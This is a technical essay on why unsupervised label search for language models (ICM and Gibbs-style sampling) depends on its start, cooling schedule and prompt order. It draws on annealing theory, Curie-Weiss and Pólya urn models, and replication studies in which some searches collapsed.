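A run at β = 4 that starts with mustard and ketchup moves freely among the four combinations without mayonnaise. It takes an average of 3.7 billion updates, or more than a year at 100 updates a second, to reach the one combination that has 69% of the long-run probability. If someone stopped it after a million updates, the record would almost certainly show a run that looked well mixed but had never reached a combination with mayonnaise.

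Starting at β = 1 and raising it later helps only partly. After a few thousand updates at β = 1, a run has about a 30% chance of being at mayonnaise on both. If β then jumps to 4, the run stays in whichever group it is in, so about 30% of runs end at mayonnaise on both instead of 69%.

Qiu and colleagues trace one step of this example from mustard and ketchup, with the small probabilities set to exactly zero. They point out that a run could then never leave mayonnaise on both dishes. From that start, a run could also never reach mayonnaise on both, because each dish can get mayonnaise only if the other already has it. Ergodicity rules out such cases, and they prove that it holds whenever every labeling has a probability above zero. Language models normally give every label at least a tiny probability, so they should meet this condition. The version of the example with 0.001 also meets it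 but still needs billions of updates.

### The older methods behind both searches

Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, introduced the Gibbs sampler to restore blurred and noisy pictures. Their pixels correspond to the examples in label search, and their gray levels to the labels. In their experiments each pixel depended directly on only eight neighbors, whereas in label search each label depends on all the others. Geman and Geman proved that at a fixed temperature the sampler converges from any starting picture, provided it keeps returning to every pixel, which it can do in a fixed order, such as row by row.

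Their theorem on annealing lets the temperature $T$ (which is 1/β) fall during the run. If the program keeps returning to every pixel at regular intervals, and the temperature falls to zero slowly enough that at update $t$

$$T(t) \geq \frac{N\Delta}{\ln t}$$

then the probability of ending at a best picture approaches one. Here $N$ is the number of places to update and $\Delta$ is the difference in log probability between the best and worst pictures. If several pictures tie for best, each is equally likely, so even ideal annealing can give different results with different seeds.

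Geman and Geman considered this schedule far too slow for practical use and cooled faster in their own experiments. Even the two-sauce example would need 300^8 updates, about 6.6 × 10^19, to reach β = 4 on this schedule. ICM's temperature also falls with the logarithm of the step number, but much faster than the theorem allows. In units of log probability, the constant in its schedule is about 0.2 (10 divided by an α of 50). With 128 labels and a difference of 100 between the best and worst log probabilities, the theorem would require a constant of 12,800.

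At a temperature of zero, the Gibbs sampler becomes greedy and always takes the most probable label. Besag (1986), in *On the Statistical Analysis of Dirty Pictures*, proposed a method of this kind, *iterated conditional modes*. It goes from pixel to pixel and gives each one the color that is most probable given the recorded image and the current colors of its neighbors, until nothing changes. (Its usual abbreviation has the same three letters as internal coherence maximization.)

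ICM picks the labels it proposes in the same way as Besag's method, but Besag's method needs no temperature. Its changes never lower the probability of the whole picture, so there is no loss to accept or reject, and the method stops at a local optimum. ICM's proposals can lower its score. That could not happen if ICM used coherence to score a complete labeling and the chain rule held, and the temperature would then have no effect except on repairs.

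Mutual predictability resembles the *pseudo-likelihood*, which Besag introduced in 1975. The pseudo-likelihood is the product of each variable's probability given all the others. It is a substitute for the ordinary likelihood, which often requires a sum over every possible configuration (Takabatake and Akaho, 2026, *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*).

Qiu and colleagues make the same comparison, but statisticians usually use pseudo-likelihood to find model parameters that make fixed data predictable, while label search keeps the model fixed and changes the labels. Pseudo-likelihood can be good for estimating parameters without being good for finding the most probable labeling. In the altered sauces example, it picks mayonnaise on both dishes, although each of the other four combinations is almost five times as probable.

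### When the predictions fit no single distribution

Language models satisfy the chain rule only approximately. A model defines a consistent probability for a text in one fixed order. But to redraw a label, the program has to put that label's example at the end of the prompt, and the model's predictions from these reordered prompts are not guaranteed to be consistent with each other. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a formal bound on the error as an open question.

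Gelman's *Iterative imputation and incoherent Gibbs sampling* gives a simple example of how Gibbs sampling can go wrong. One rule draws x independently of y, and another draws y close to x. No joint distribution fits both rules, because if y depends on x, then x must also depend on y. The distribution of the resulting pairs therefore depends on whether the program stops after drawing x or after drawing y.

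The same thing can happen with labels. Suppose a model gives claim A a 0.5 probability of being True whatever the label on claim B, but gives B the same label as A with a probability of 0.9. If the program alternates between the two claims and stops after redrawing B, the labels match 90% of the time. If it stops after redrawing A, they match 50% of the time. If it picks claims at random, they match 70% of the time in the long run. Coherence also depends on the order of the claims. If the model gives B on its own a 0.5 probability of being True, labeling both claims True has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with A first, but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with B first.

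*Dependency Networks for Inference, Collaborative Filtering, and Data Visualization* (Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues, 2000) studies networks that learn a separate prediction rule for each variable and combine the rules through Gibbs-style updates. Its section *Definition and Basic Properties* shows that updating in a fixed order leads to a single long-run distribution, as long as every rule gives every value some probability. The starting labels therefore don't matter in the long run, even when the rules conflict. But that distribution depends on the order of the updates, and it probably conflicts with many of the rules that produced it.

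They found both properties disturbing but expected the effects to be small when all the rules come from the same data, because the rules should then nearly agree. Gelman, writing about filling in missing data, calls the problem a theoretical oddity and doubts that it matters in practice.

Takabatake and Akaho are less sure that almost agreeing is enough, because a small change in the update probabilities can greatly change the long-run distribution. In the sauce example, when one dish has mayonnaise, the model gives each alternative for the other dish a probability of about 0.0033. If each of those probabilities doubled to 0.0066 and nothing else changed, a run at β = 4 would switch away from mayonnaise on both dishes about 16 times as often but return to it no more often than before. The long-run share of mayonnaise on both would fall from 69% to 12%.

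They also prove a bound for updates in random order, the kind that Qiu and colleagues use. Let $p$ be any joint distribution, $\theta$ the prediction rules, and $\pi$ the long-run distribution that the rules produce. Let $D_i(p, q)$ be the average difference between what $p$ and $q$ predict for variable $i$ given all the others, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Then

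$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(p, \pi) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(p, \theta)$$

If the rules are close to the predictions of some real joint distribution, the predictions of the long-run distribution will be close to them too. The researchers tested this on networks of 12 two-valued variables, which are small enough to calculate exactly, and found that the two distances were similar. For one network trained on 100,000 samples, the distances were 0.0068 and 0.0074.

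But the bound covers only predictions of one variable from all the rest. With the small probabilities set to zero, the sauces example gives the same predictions for each dish whether mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3 or 0.05. The bound doesn't distinguish these two cases, although they differ on which combination is most probable. In label search, a model's predictions could be almost consistent without determining which of two concepts a long run would favor.

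Qiu and colleagues write that their algorithm reaches good labelings even when the chain rule holds only approximately. Their proof uses the chain rule at its central step, so the theorem can't support this claim, and the evidence has to come from experiments. One way to check the chain rule is to calculate the coherence of a single labeling with the examples in several random orders. If the rule held exactly, every order would give the same number. If the numbers vary by more than the difference in coherence between two competing labelings, that difference is not a good reason to prefer either one.

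## Why does the result depend on the start and the order?

A run can end in the wrong labeling because its labels reinforce each other, because its first few labels decide the later ones, or because it stops accepting score-lowering changes too early. Each mechanism has a small mathematical model that can be solved exactly. These models illustrate why a run depends on its start, but their numbers don't measure any language model. The order of the examples in the prompt also matters, because it changes the score itself. Researchers have tested this effect on real language models.

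### Labels that reinforce each other

In the sauces example, only two dishes were linked. In a dataset of hundreds of examples, every label is evidence about every other. The simplest model of this is the Curie-Weiss model from physics. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025) traces it to attempts by Curie and Weiss to explain how a material can become magnetic on its own. In the model, every atom pulls every other atom into line with it.

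Here each atom's direction stands for a label, which is either right (it follows the intended concept) or wrong (it follows the inverted one). Let $s$ be the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The program picks a label at random and redraws it, and the new label is right with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2cs}}$$

The *coupling* $c$ sets how strongly each label follows the majority. Updating labels this way is Gibbs sampling, which physicists call Glauber dynamics. The inverse temperature β multiplies the coupling, so a coupling of 0.5 at β = 1 becomes 2 at β = 4.

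Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, show that with $n$ labels, one update changes $s$, the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, by about $(\tanh(cs) - s)/n$ on average. The term $\tanh(cs)$ is the chance of drawing a right label minus the chance of drawing a wrong one. At a coupling of $c = 0.8$, the next label has a 58% chance of joining a 60% majority, so the majority shrinks. At $c = 1.5$ the chance is 65%, so the majority grows until 93% of the labels are on one side. If that side is right, $s$ is 0.86. The formula is symmetric, so $s = -0.86$, with 93% of the labels wrong, is just as stable.

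Weak coupling doesn't solve the problem, because when the coupling is 1 or less, the labels drift back to half and half and never settle on any concept. A search needs reinforcement to find a concept, but the same reinforcement can keep it stuck on the wrong one.

To get from the wrong state to the right one, a run has to pass through labelings that are about half right, which are improbable. Apart from a constant, the log of the long-run probability of a given $s$, divided by the number of labels, is

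$$\frac{c s^2}{2} + H\!\left(\frac{1+s}{2}\right)$$

The first term increases with agreement. The second is the entropy $H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which measures how many labelings have that share of right labels. At a coupling of 1.5, the sum is 0.808 in either stable state and 0.693 when half the labels are right. The difference of 0.115 per label is the barrier between the states.

The barrier would be much higher without the entropy term. With 100 labels, the loss of agreement lowers the log probability by about 55, but the greater number of half-and-half labelings offsets 44 of that, leaving a barrier of 11.5. The escape time therefore scales as $e^{11.5}$, or about 100,000, for 100 labels, and as $e^{29.5}$, or more than 6 trillion, for 256.

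*Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (2019) explains that the average crossing time also depends on how sharply the curve bends at the bottom and top of the barrier. Here, that multiplies the factors above by about 11 updates per label. A run with 100 labels then needs about 115 million updates to cross, which takes 13 days at 100 updates a second. With 256 labels, crossing takes about 6 million years at the same rate.

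A run stuck in the wrong state is hard to detect because it soon fluctuates around a steady level, as a run in the right state does. Levin and colleagues prove that if a run's labels can't cross to the other side, its starting point within its own side stops affecting it after order $n \log n$ updates.

So far the two states have been equally good. A model that knows something about the concept will favor the right label even when the other labels are evenly split. We can add this as a bias $h$:

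$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(cs+h)}}$$

A small bias makes the wrong state less durable, and a large enough one removes it, so that every start leads to the right state. *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder* (2021) calls this threshold the critical magnetic field. At a coupling of 1.5 it is $h = 0.208$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.60 for the right label when the other labels are evenly split.

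| Coupling | Labels on the majority side, without bias | Barrier per label, without bias | Escape factor for 100 labels, without bias | Probability of the right label that removes the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 0.024 | 11 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.115 | 100,000 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.327 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.809 | 1.4 × 10^35 | 0.93 |

Below the boundary, a bad start is much harder to undo in a larger dataset. If each example alone favors the right label with probability 0.55 and the coupling is 1.5, there is still a wrong state, in which 90% of the labels are wrong. The escape factor is 66 for 100 labels and about 45,000 for 256.

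Path dependence should therefore be worst for weakly salient concepts. If the model can easily detect a concept in each example, the bias removes the wrong state, and the starting labels affect only how long the run takes. If the concept is faint, the majority among the early labels can determine the result. This fits the experiment with flipped film reviews, where the Llama model didn't reliably follow the inverted labels, so an inverted labeling of that dataset would probably not last once the program redrew its labels. Larger models follow flipped patterns better, which means the coupling is stronger, so they may need a stronger bias to avoid the wrong state. The bias can also favor a wrong concept, such as political leaning instead of correctness, and if it is strong enough, it removes the right state.

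Qiu and colleagues saw something like this reinforcement in preliminary runs of their Gibbs-style search. Answers occasionally collapsed into a narrow pattern with high coherence but poor accuracy, and results varied much more between seeds. They reduced both problems by *anchoring* the search, which means giving equal weight to the model's predictions from the current answers and its predictions from the initial context.

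In the Curie-Weiss model, this kind of anchoring raises the coupling needed for two states from 1 to 2, if the initial context contains no information about the labels. But it also weakens helpful reinforcement. With a coupling of 1.5 and a probability of 0.55 for the right label, unanchored runs end at about 95% or 10% right, depending on the start. Anchored runs agree with each other, but they all end at about 65% right, much worse than the better unanchored result.

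### Early labels that decide the later ones

In the Curie-Weiss model every example has a label from the beginning, but ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds the rest one at a time, which gives the early labels more influence. The simplest model of this early influence is the *Pólya urn*.

An urn holds four white and four black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same color, and repeats. If white stands for right and black for wrong, the chance that the next label is right equals the share of right labels so far. The share eventually settles, but at a different value in each run. With four balls of each color at the start, the final share $x$ follows the Beta(4,4) distribution, whose density is proportional to $x^3(1-x)^3$. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1/6. About one run in five ends with fewer than 28% or more than 72%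 of its labels right.

Most of this variation comes from the beginning. The first eight labels the program adds account for half of the variance in the final share, even if thousands more follow. If each of 120 new labels were an independent coin flip, the standard deviation of their share would be less than 0.05.

The urn has no bias towards the right answer, but we can add one by putting in extra balls for what the model already knows. Suppose the model's knowledge of a concept adds 20 white balls for the right answer and 4 black ones for the wrong answer. If all eight starting labels are wrong, they add 8 more black balls, and white still leads 20 to 12. If the model's knowledge added only 5 white balls and 4 black ones, white would trail 5 to 12 after the same start.

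An urn run can end with a share of 28% even when the search hasn't failed. The chance of adding a right label and then a wrong one is 4/8 × 4/9, the same as in the opposite order, so the urn satisfies the chain rule. Its runs differ because the starting labels leave real uncertainty about what comes next, and each run is a fair draw from the possibilities.

Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for *simple bootstrap*, a method in which a model answers questions one at a time, with all its earlier answers in context. If β = 1 and the chain rule holds, simple bootstrap samples from the same distribution as Gibbs sampling. The gap between the two distributions grows roughly in proportion to |β − 1|.

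The urn also has the *martingale property*, which means that adding a randomly drawn label changes the share of right labels but leaves it the same on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) treats this as a basic requirement for any learner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. If a model violates it, its predictions can shift on average just because its own output is added to its input. A label search feeds the model's output back to it as evidence at every step.

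ICM always proposes the most probable label instead of drawing one at random, and in the urn this means the starting majority decides every later label. From a start of five right labels and three wrong, random draws give the next label a 62.5% chance of being right, and right labels end up in the majority in 77% of runs. If the program always takes the most probable label, every later label is right, so a run with 128 labels in total ends with 125 right. From a start of three right and five wrong, it ends with only three right.

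If the eight starting labels are fair coin flips, right labels outnumber wrong ones in 36% of starts, wrong labels outnumber right ones in 36%, and the two tie in 27%. In a tie, the ninth label decides the outcome. Half of all runs therefore end with almost every label right, and the other half with almost every label wrong. Either result looks much more coherent than a typical random labeling, and no one can tell from a single run that a different start would have reversed it.

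Gibbs sampling raises the probabilities to a power β, which puts it between the two methods. At β = 4, when the labels are split 5–3, the next label has an 89% chance of joining the majority. For any β above 1, a long urn run ends with nearly all the labels the same.

Unlike an urn, ICM can go back and change a label. But if it chose labels as the urn model does, going back wouldn't help, because it would propose the majority label again. The content of the examples can help, because a language model reads the claim as well as the labels. It can give a sufficiently clear example the right label even when most of the labels so far are wrong, and that example then counts as evidence for the right concept. A few such examples can reverse a bad start if they come early, but after a hundred wrong labels they have much more to outweigh. The urn with extra balls leaves out this effect because it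 gives every example the same evidence.

### Cooling too fast

Simulated annealing is supposed to escape a bad start by accepting some losses. How slowly it must cool to do so reliably depends on how deep the traps are. The depth of a labeling is the largest drop below its own score that a run must accept on the way to a best labeling, if it takes the easiest route. Let $d^*$ be the depth of the deepest trap. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, proved exactly when the chance of being at a best labeling approaches one. The temperature $T(t)$ at step $t$ has to fall to zero, and

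$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} e^{-d^*/T(t)} = \infty$$

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain the condition in terms of a run's repeated attempts to leave a trap. If the trap has depth $d^*$, each attempt succeeds with a probability of about $e^{-d^*/T}$. When these probabilities add up to infinity, there will always be another successful attempt. Otherwise, the successes eventually stop, and the run may remain in the trap forever. For the schedule $T(t) = d/\ln t$, the sum is infinite only if $d$ is at least $d^*$.

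With its published settings, ICM's temperature behaves like $10.1/\ln n$ after many steps (10.1 is 10 divided by the cooling rate of 0.99). If we ignore the floor of 0.01, which no real run reaches, this schedule would cool slowly enough only for traps up to 10.1 score units deep. At α = 50, that depth equals a fall of 0.2 in summed log probability, which is roughly the effect of the model's probability for one label dropping from 0.90 to 0.74 while nothing else changes.

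The chance of escaping a trap 20 units deep quickly disappears. If every step were an attempt to leave it, the success probabilities would add up to about 0.23 over an endless run. The first step contributes 0.14 of that, and all the steps after the tenth together contribute 0.014, so running the program for longer would make almost no difference.

The Curie-Weiss model has far deeper traps. Suppose there are 100 labels, all wrong, with a coupling of 1.5. If the program corrects them one at a time, the mutual predictability sum falls by about 65 before it starts to rise again. At α = 50, that is a drop of more than 3,000 score units, about 300 times what the schedule would cover. Lowering α to 20 reduces the drop to about 1,300 units, which is still far more than the schedule would cover.

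Even the figure of 10.1 is too favorable to ICM, because ICM's greedy proposals don't meet the theorem's conditions and may never include the step that leads out of a trap. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of complete solutions, while ICM keeps adding examples. The theorem therefore describes what an ordinary annealing program could do with ICM's schedule, but doesn't guarantee anything about ICM itself.

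Meeting the conditions would be little use in practice anyway. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis compare the guarantee for annealing with slow cooling to the one for a random walk that records the best solution it has seen. For very long runs, the bound on the chance of missing the best solution falls faster for the random walk. They conclude that such results involve enormous constants and can't even establish that annealing is better than checking every solution.

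They are more positive about annealing in practice. It beat the best known methods on some problems and lost to specialized ones on others. It can work partly because a trap may have many ways out, which together can make escape likely even if each has only a tiny chance of success. Results also depended on the cooling schedule. In one comparison of three schedules on the problem of dividing a network into two parts, solution quality differed by as much as 10%. In label search, a different schedule may well lead to different labels, and theory gives little help in choosing a schedule.

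### The order of examples in the prompt

All three models treat the existing labels as an unordered collection, but a program has to put them in some order in the prompt. An ideal Bayesian learner would ignore that order if it carried no information, but language models' predictions depend on it. In a well-known 2022 study, Lu and colleagues changed only the order of the examples in a prompt, and accuracy ranged from near the best results of the time to near chance.

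More recent measurements show smaller effects for typical prompts. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, most with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each task, they used ten sets of examples and showed each set in the same ten random orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when they changed the order and 2.3 points when they changed the examples. For GPT-5 nano, the order mattered more than the choice of examples.

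Li and colleagues could find a good order by testing up to 128 orders on a separate set of labeled questions, and about 250 questions were enough. Label search has no such set. It also could not reuse a good order from a different dataset, because orders that worked well on one math dataset did no better than average on another.

Much larger effects appear when a model has to summarize a long list. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models lists of up to 2,000 items, such as film reviews, and asked which of two labels was more common. In the main test, 55% of the items had one label and 45% the other. When only the order of the items changed, every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders, and some models' by about 90.

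Models usually did best when the majority items came first, and often did worse than with a random order when those items came in the middle or at the end. The pattern still appeared with 100 items. Telling the models to consider every item, or to count in groups, did not consistently improve their results. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers, and 72% were mainly about items from the beginning of the list.

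This task differs from label search, where the prompt shows the labels and the model predicts one more. But label search also requires the model to combine evidence from many examples, and if the model gives the first ones extra weight there too, early lock-in gets worse. The random starting labels already influence the result by coming first in the run. If the program lists examples in the order it labeled them, those labels also come first in the prompt, where they may count the most.

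Qiu and colleagues don't expect order to be a severe problem, because the examples in such prompts are usually well mixed. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this, since the extreme gaps came from lists that grouped items by label. But Li and colleagues used random orders and still found that order mattered almost as much as the choice of examples. ICM's prompts may also be less well mixed. Its acceptance rule favors easy examples early in the run, so a prompt in labeling order would tend to go from easy to hard.

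Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) report a more favorable measurement in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They gave Qwen models random sequences of zeros and ones and compared their predictions of the next symbol with those of an ideal Bayesian learner. After 256 symbols, a 7-billion-parameter model lost only 0.020 bits per prediction relative to the ideal learner, and a 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.011. They also prove that the average loss from using a single order equals the loss that would remain after averaging the predictions over all orders, plus an extra loss from not averaging. That extra loss can't be larger than the total, so here it was at most 0.020 bits per prediction.

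A loss of 0.020 bits is small for one prediction, but ICM adds up the log probabilities of all the labels and multiplies the sum by α. Over 256 labels, this loss lowers the sum by about 3.5 nats, and the score by about 177 at α = 50. Sequences of zeros and ones are much simpler than claims about the world, so the effect of order on real datasets could be larger.

Much smaller effects could change ICM's decisions. Suppose a set has 100 labels, each with a probability of 0.90, and a new prompt order randomly moves each probability up or down by one percentage point. The score would typically change by 5 or 6 units. At step 100, where the temperature is 1.8, a fall of that size would reduce the chance of accepting an otherwise neutral change from 100% to about 5%.

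ICM's pseudocode doesn't specify the order of the examples in the prompt, and the choice affects what we can learn from repeated runs. If the program shuffles the examples every time it builds a prompt, the same labeling gets a different score each time, and the program will sometimes accept or reject a change because of the shuffle. If it lists the examples in the order it labeled them, the prompt order depends on the seed, so two runs can rank the same two complete labelings differently. Using one fixed order for every run prevents this, but then all the runs share whatever bias that order has.

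## What happens when the same search is run again?

In the original ICM experiments, repeated runs gave almost the same accuracy. When another team ran the official code, accuracy rose and then collapsed partway through. The largest repeated experiment used Gibbs sampling instead of ICM, and its 100 runs diverged as the search went on.

### Three runs of ICM

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on ICM's labels and tested them on separate questions, with three runs per dataset. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, and on golden labels, except on Alpaca, where they used ordinary human labels instead of golden ones. The ± figures show the variation between runs.

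| Dataset and model | Accuracy before training | ICM labels | Golden or human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 48% | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.5 (golden) | 75.1 ± 0.7 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 70B | 60% | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 92.0 ± 1.0 (golden) | 81.9 ± 1.6 |
| Alpaca, Llama 70B | 50% | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 0.6 (human) | 65.2 ± 0.5 |

ICM scored within about a percentage point of golden labels on two datasets and beat human labels on the third. Contrast-consistent search reached only 67%, 63% and 53% on the same datasets.

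The small differences between runs are weaker evidence about the search than they seem. Golden labels are the same in every run, so the variation of 0.5 to 1.0 points in the accuracy of models trained on them must come from training. ICM's variation is no larger, so either a new search hardly changes the trained model's accuracy, or all three runs used labels from a single search. Wen and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the search for each run.

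The researchers were suspicious of such good results at first, so they reran the experiment several times on different datasets, removed the golden labels from the data file in case the program was using them, and had a coauthor replicate the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku's base model with separate code. These checks make an accidental leak less likely, but the researchers don't report how much the reruns differed.

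There is even less evidence about repeatability for the variant for large datasets. Wen and colleagues used its labels to train a reward model, which scores responses so that another model can learn from the scores. The resulting chat assistant did about as well on average as one based on human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. They trained only one assistant of each kind, so the comparison can't show how repeatable the result is.

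A trained model's accuracy is also an indirect measure of the labels it was trained on. Training can smooth over scattered mistakes, so two quite different labelings may produce equally good models. Models can also differ in quality when their labels are equally accurate. Wen and colleagues made a set of labels as accurate as ICM's but with random mistakes, and used each set as examples in prompts. The models did substantially better with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels, even the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task.

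### Starting from wrong labels

The eight random starting labels are rarely all wrong, and Wen and colleagues never saw this happen by chance. To test it deliberately, they ran ICM on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, starting from golden, random or entirely wrong labels. They then used the resulting labels as examples in prompts.

Random starts gave about the same average accuracy as golden starts, with slightly more variation. Starts with all eight labels wrong lowered accuracy moderately. Wen and colleagues attribute the recovery to ICM's ability to return to early labels and correct them. In the urn model with greedy choices, eight wrong labels at the start would have made every later label wrong, so the language model's knowledge of the claims outweighed the bad examples.

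TruthfulQA is an easy dataset for this test, though, because its consistency rule relies on golden labels. A run might recover less well on a dataset without such a rule. A larger model might do better because it is more accurate about which claims are true, or worse because it is also better at following flipped labels.

Starting with eight wrong labels is a milder test than starting with every example labeled, which left the search stuck in preliminary trials. Wen and colleagues give no figures for those trials.

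Removing the consistency rule made runs less alike. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was only moderately worse without the rule, because the search rarely collapsed to the same label for every example, but on Alpaca it almost always collapsed. Wen and colleagues conclude that removing the rule often leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged but increases the variance. A user without golden labels could easily notice that every label is the same and start again, but a partial collapse would be much harder to notice.

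### A reproduction that collapsed

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues reported that they couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the official code. Their team included Fabien Roger, a co-author of the original ICM paper. They tracked label accuracy as the program worked through a batch of 256 examples. On Alpaca, accuracy rose to about 75%, but before the batch was complete it fell to about 46%, which is no better than guessing. On the blog-post gender task, it reached about 65% and then gradually fell to about 60%.

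They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that they had used the same settings as the original experiments. Other researchers told them about similar problems.

These figures measure the labels themselves, so they aren't directly comparable with the table above. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labeled example gave test accuracy within a point of prompts with golden examples, so poor labels in a prompt don't always do much harm. But fine-tuning a model on labels that are wrong more than half the time is unlikely to reach 68%. The two teams' searches probably ended in very different labelings, and nobody has explained why.

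Random labels after the peak would explain only part of the fall on Alpaca. If the peak came at 100 labels, 75 of them right, and the program labeled the other 156 examples by coin flip, about 60% of the full batch would be right. So unless the peak came very early, the program added mostly wrong labels or changed right ones to wrong.

The search may have drifted towards labeling every claim False. The weak consistency rule allows this, and about half of the labels would then be right. This is a guess, and the accuracy curves can't confirm it.

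Shrivastava and colleagues decided it would be unfair to stop the search at its peak accuracy and report 75%, because only the golden labels showed where the peak was and accuracy didn't stay high for long.

Searches take so much compute that it is hard to find out how common such collapses are. By the paper's estimate, labeling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 passes through the model. A single search over 2,560 examples would take at least 3.3 million, enough to search the same 256 examples with a hundred different seeds.

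### How much does the search add?

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested simpler methods that don't calculate mutual predictability. They took the gap between a model's accuracy without examples or training and its accuracy with golden labels, and measured how much of it each method closed. Putting two randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning on labels generated with such prompts closed 62–96%.

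Their best simple method works in rounds:

1. The model labels a random subset of the data without any examples.
2. Eight of those predictions, half True and half False, become the examples in a prompt for labeling another subset.
3. The new predictions become the examples in a longer prompt for the final task.

After each round, the program removes contradictions by relying on the model's most confident prediction for each question. This closed 83–100% of the gap when using prompts and 91–99% when using fine-tuning. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on the model's unaided predictions, with contradictions removed, was enough to almost match golden labels.

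That leaves little for the search to contribute on these datasets. Wen and colleagues report a gap of about 30 points on GSM8K, and 9% of that is less than three points. Mutual predictability may still help indirectly, because each round chooses labels that fit the earlier ones, which tends to make the whole set more predictable, as Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge. But two rounds seem to get most of that benefit without temperatures, rejected labels or hours of computing.

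Two people who had worked on replications came to similar conclusions in the comments on the blog post by Wen and colleagues. One, a mentor of follow-up work, had become more skeptical that mutual predictability was essential. The other thought that consistency and the words describing each task in the prompt, such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", mattered much more.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) report evidence in favor of coherent labels. They used ICM to label claims about how people in 13 countries would answer survey questions, then gave a chat model these labels as examples. In the runs with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the chat model predicted the majority answer to new questions 71.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 71.2% with golden labels. Results were similarly close for US political groups (81.9% against 81.0%)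 and for people who preferred different styles of response (78.7% against 79.2%).

They then scrambled ICM's labels to make them less coherent without changing their accuracy. On the country surveys, they report a drop of about eight points in test accuracy, although their results for individual folds imply a drop of less than five. Across six models and four datasets, the scrambled labels did worse in 23 of 24 combinations.

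Coherent labels therefore seem to be better examples than equally accurate scrambled ones. But this doesn't show that finding them requires a search. The simple methods also take their labels from the model's own predictions, and Mahbub and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison.

The success of the simple methods also makes these datasets poorly suited to testing for path dependence. Shrivastava and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the first round used no examples or randomly labeled ones, and that extra rounds added at most one or two points. In the Curie-Weiss model, this corresponds to a strong bias towards the right labels, so different starts should lead to similar labelings. Agreement between runs on such tasks is weak evidence that runs would agree on tasks where another feature competes with the intended one.

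The collapse on Alpaca is therefore more surprising. A single example brings out the relevant concept, so the model plainly has it, and the fault must lie in the score or the search. Comparing the scores of the collapsed labels and the golden ones would show which. If the collapsed labels score higher, the score is at fault.

Simple methods can collapse too. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with golden labels rose by about 10 points. The simple methods improved less or not at all, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. The methods that collapsed kept generating new labels during training. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the larger dataset still didn't improve accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues haven't tested ICM at this scale.

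### One hundred Gibbs runs

Qiu and colleagues ran their faster variant of Gibbs sampling with 100 seeds on a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The model wrote full solutions to GSM8K problems instead of judging existing ones. Each run covered 100 questions over 40 rounds, and in every round the program kept a random subset of the answers.

After the collapses in their preliminary runs, Qiu and colleagues anchored the search to the initial context, but they don't give figures for how much this helped. If that context includes a run's own first answers, anchoring also ties each run more closely to its starting point.

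The table gives average accuracy over 100 runs of the anchored search, with standard errors.

| Answers kept in each round | At the start | After 40 rounds | Each run's best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.9 ± 0.5 | 35.6 ± 0.8 | 45.9 ± 0.6 |
| 45% | 24.9 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 0.6 | 41.6 ± 0.5 |
| 65% | 24.9 ± 0.5 | 31.9 ± 0.6 | 38.4 ± 0.5 |
| 85% | 24.9 ± 0.5 | 27.7 ± 0.6 | 34.6 ± 0.6 |

A standard error measures how precisely we know the average. Individual runs vary much more. With 100 runs, the standard deviation across runs is ten times the standard error, so in the first row the standard deviation grows from about 5 points at the start to 8 at the end. If the results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the runs ended between 28% and 44%.

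Some of this variation comes from the questions, because each seed also drew a new set of 100. If every answer were right or wrong independently of the others, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.3 points at the start and 4.8 at the end. The observed standard deviation is close to this at the start but much larger at the end, where taking out the chance variation leaves about 6.4 points. Answers within a run must have tended to improve or get worse together, as we would expect when each answer influences the others.

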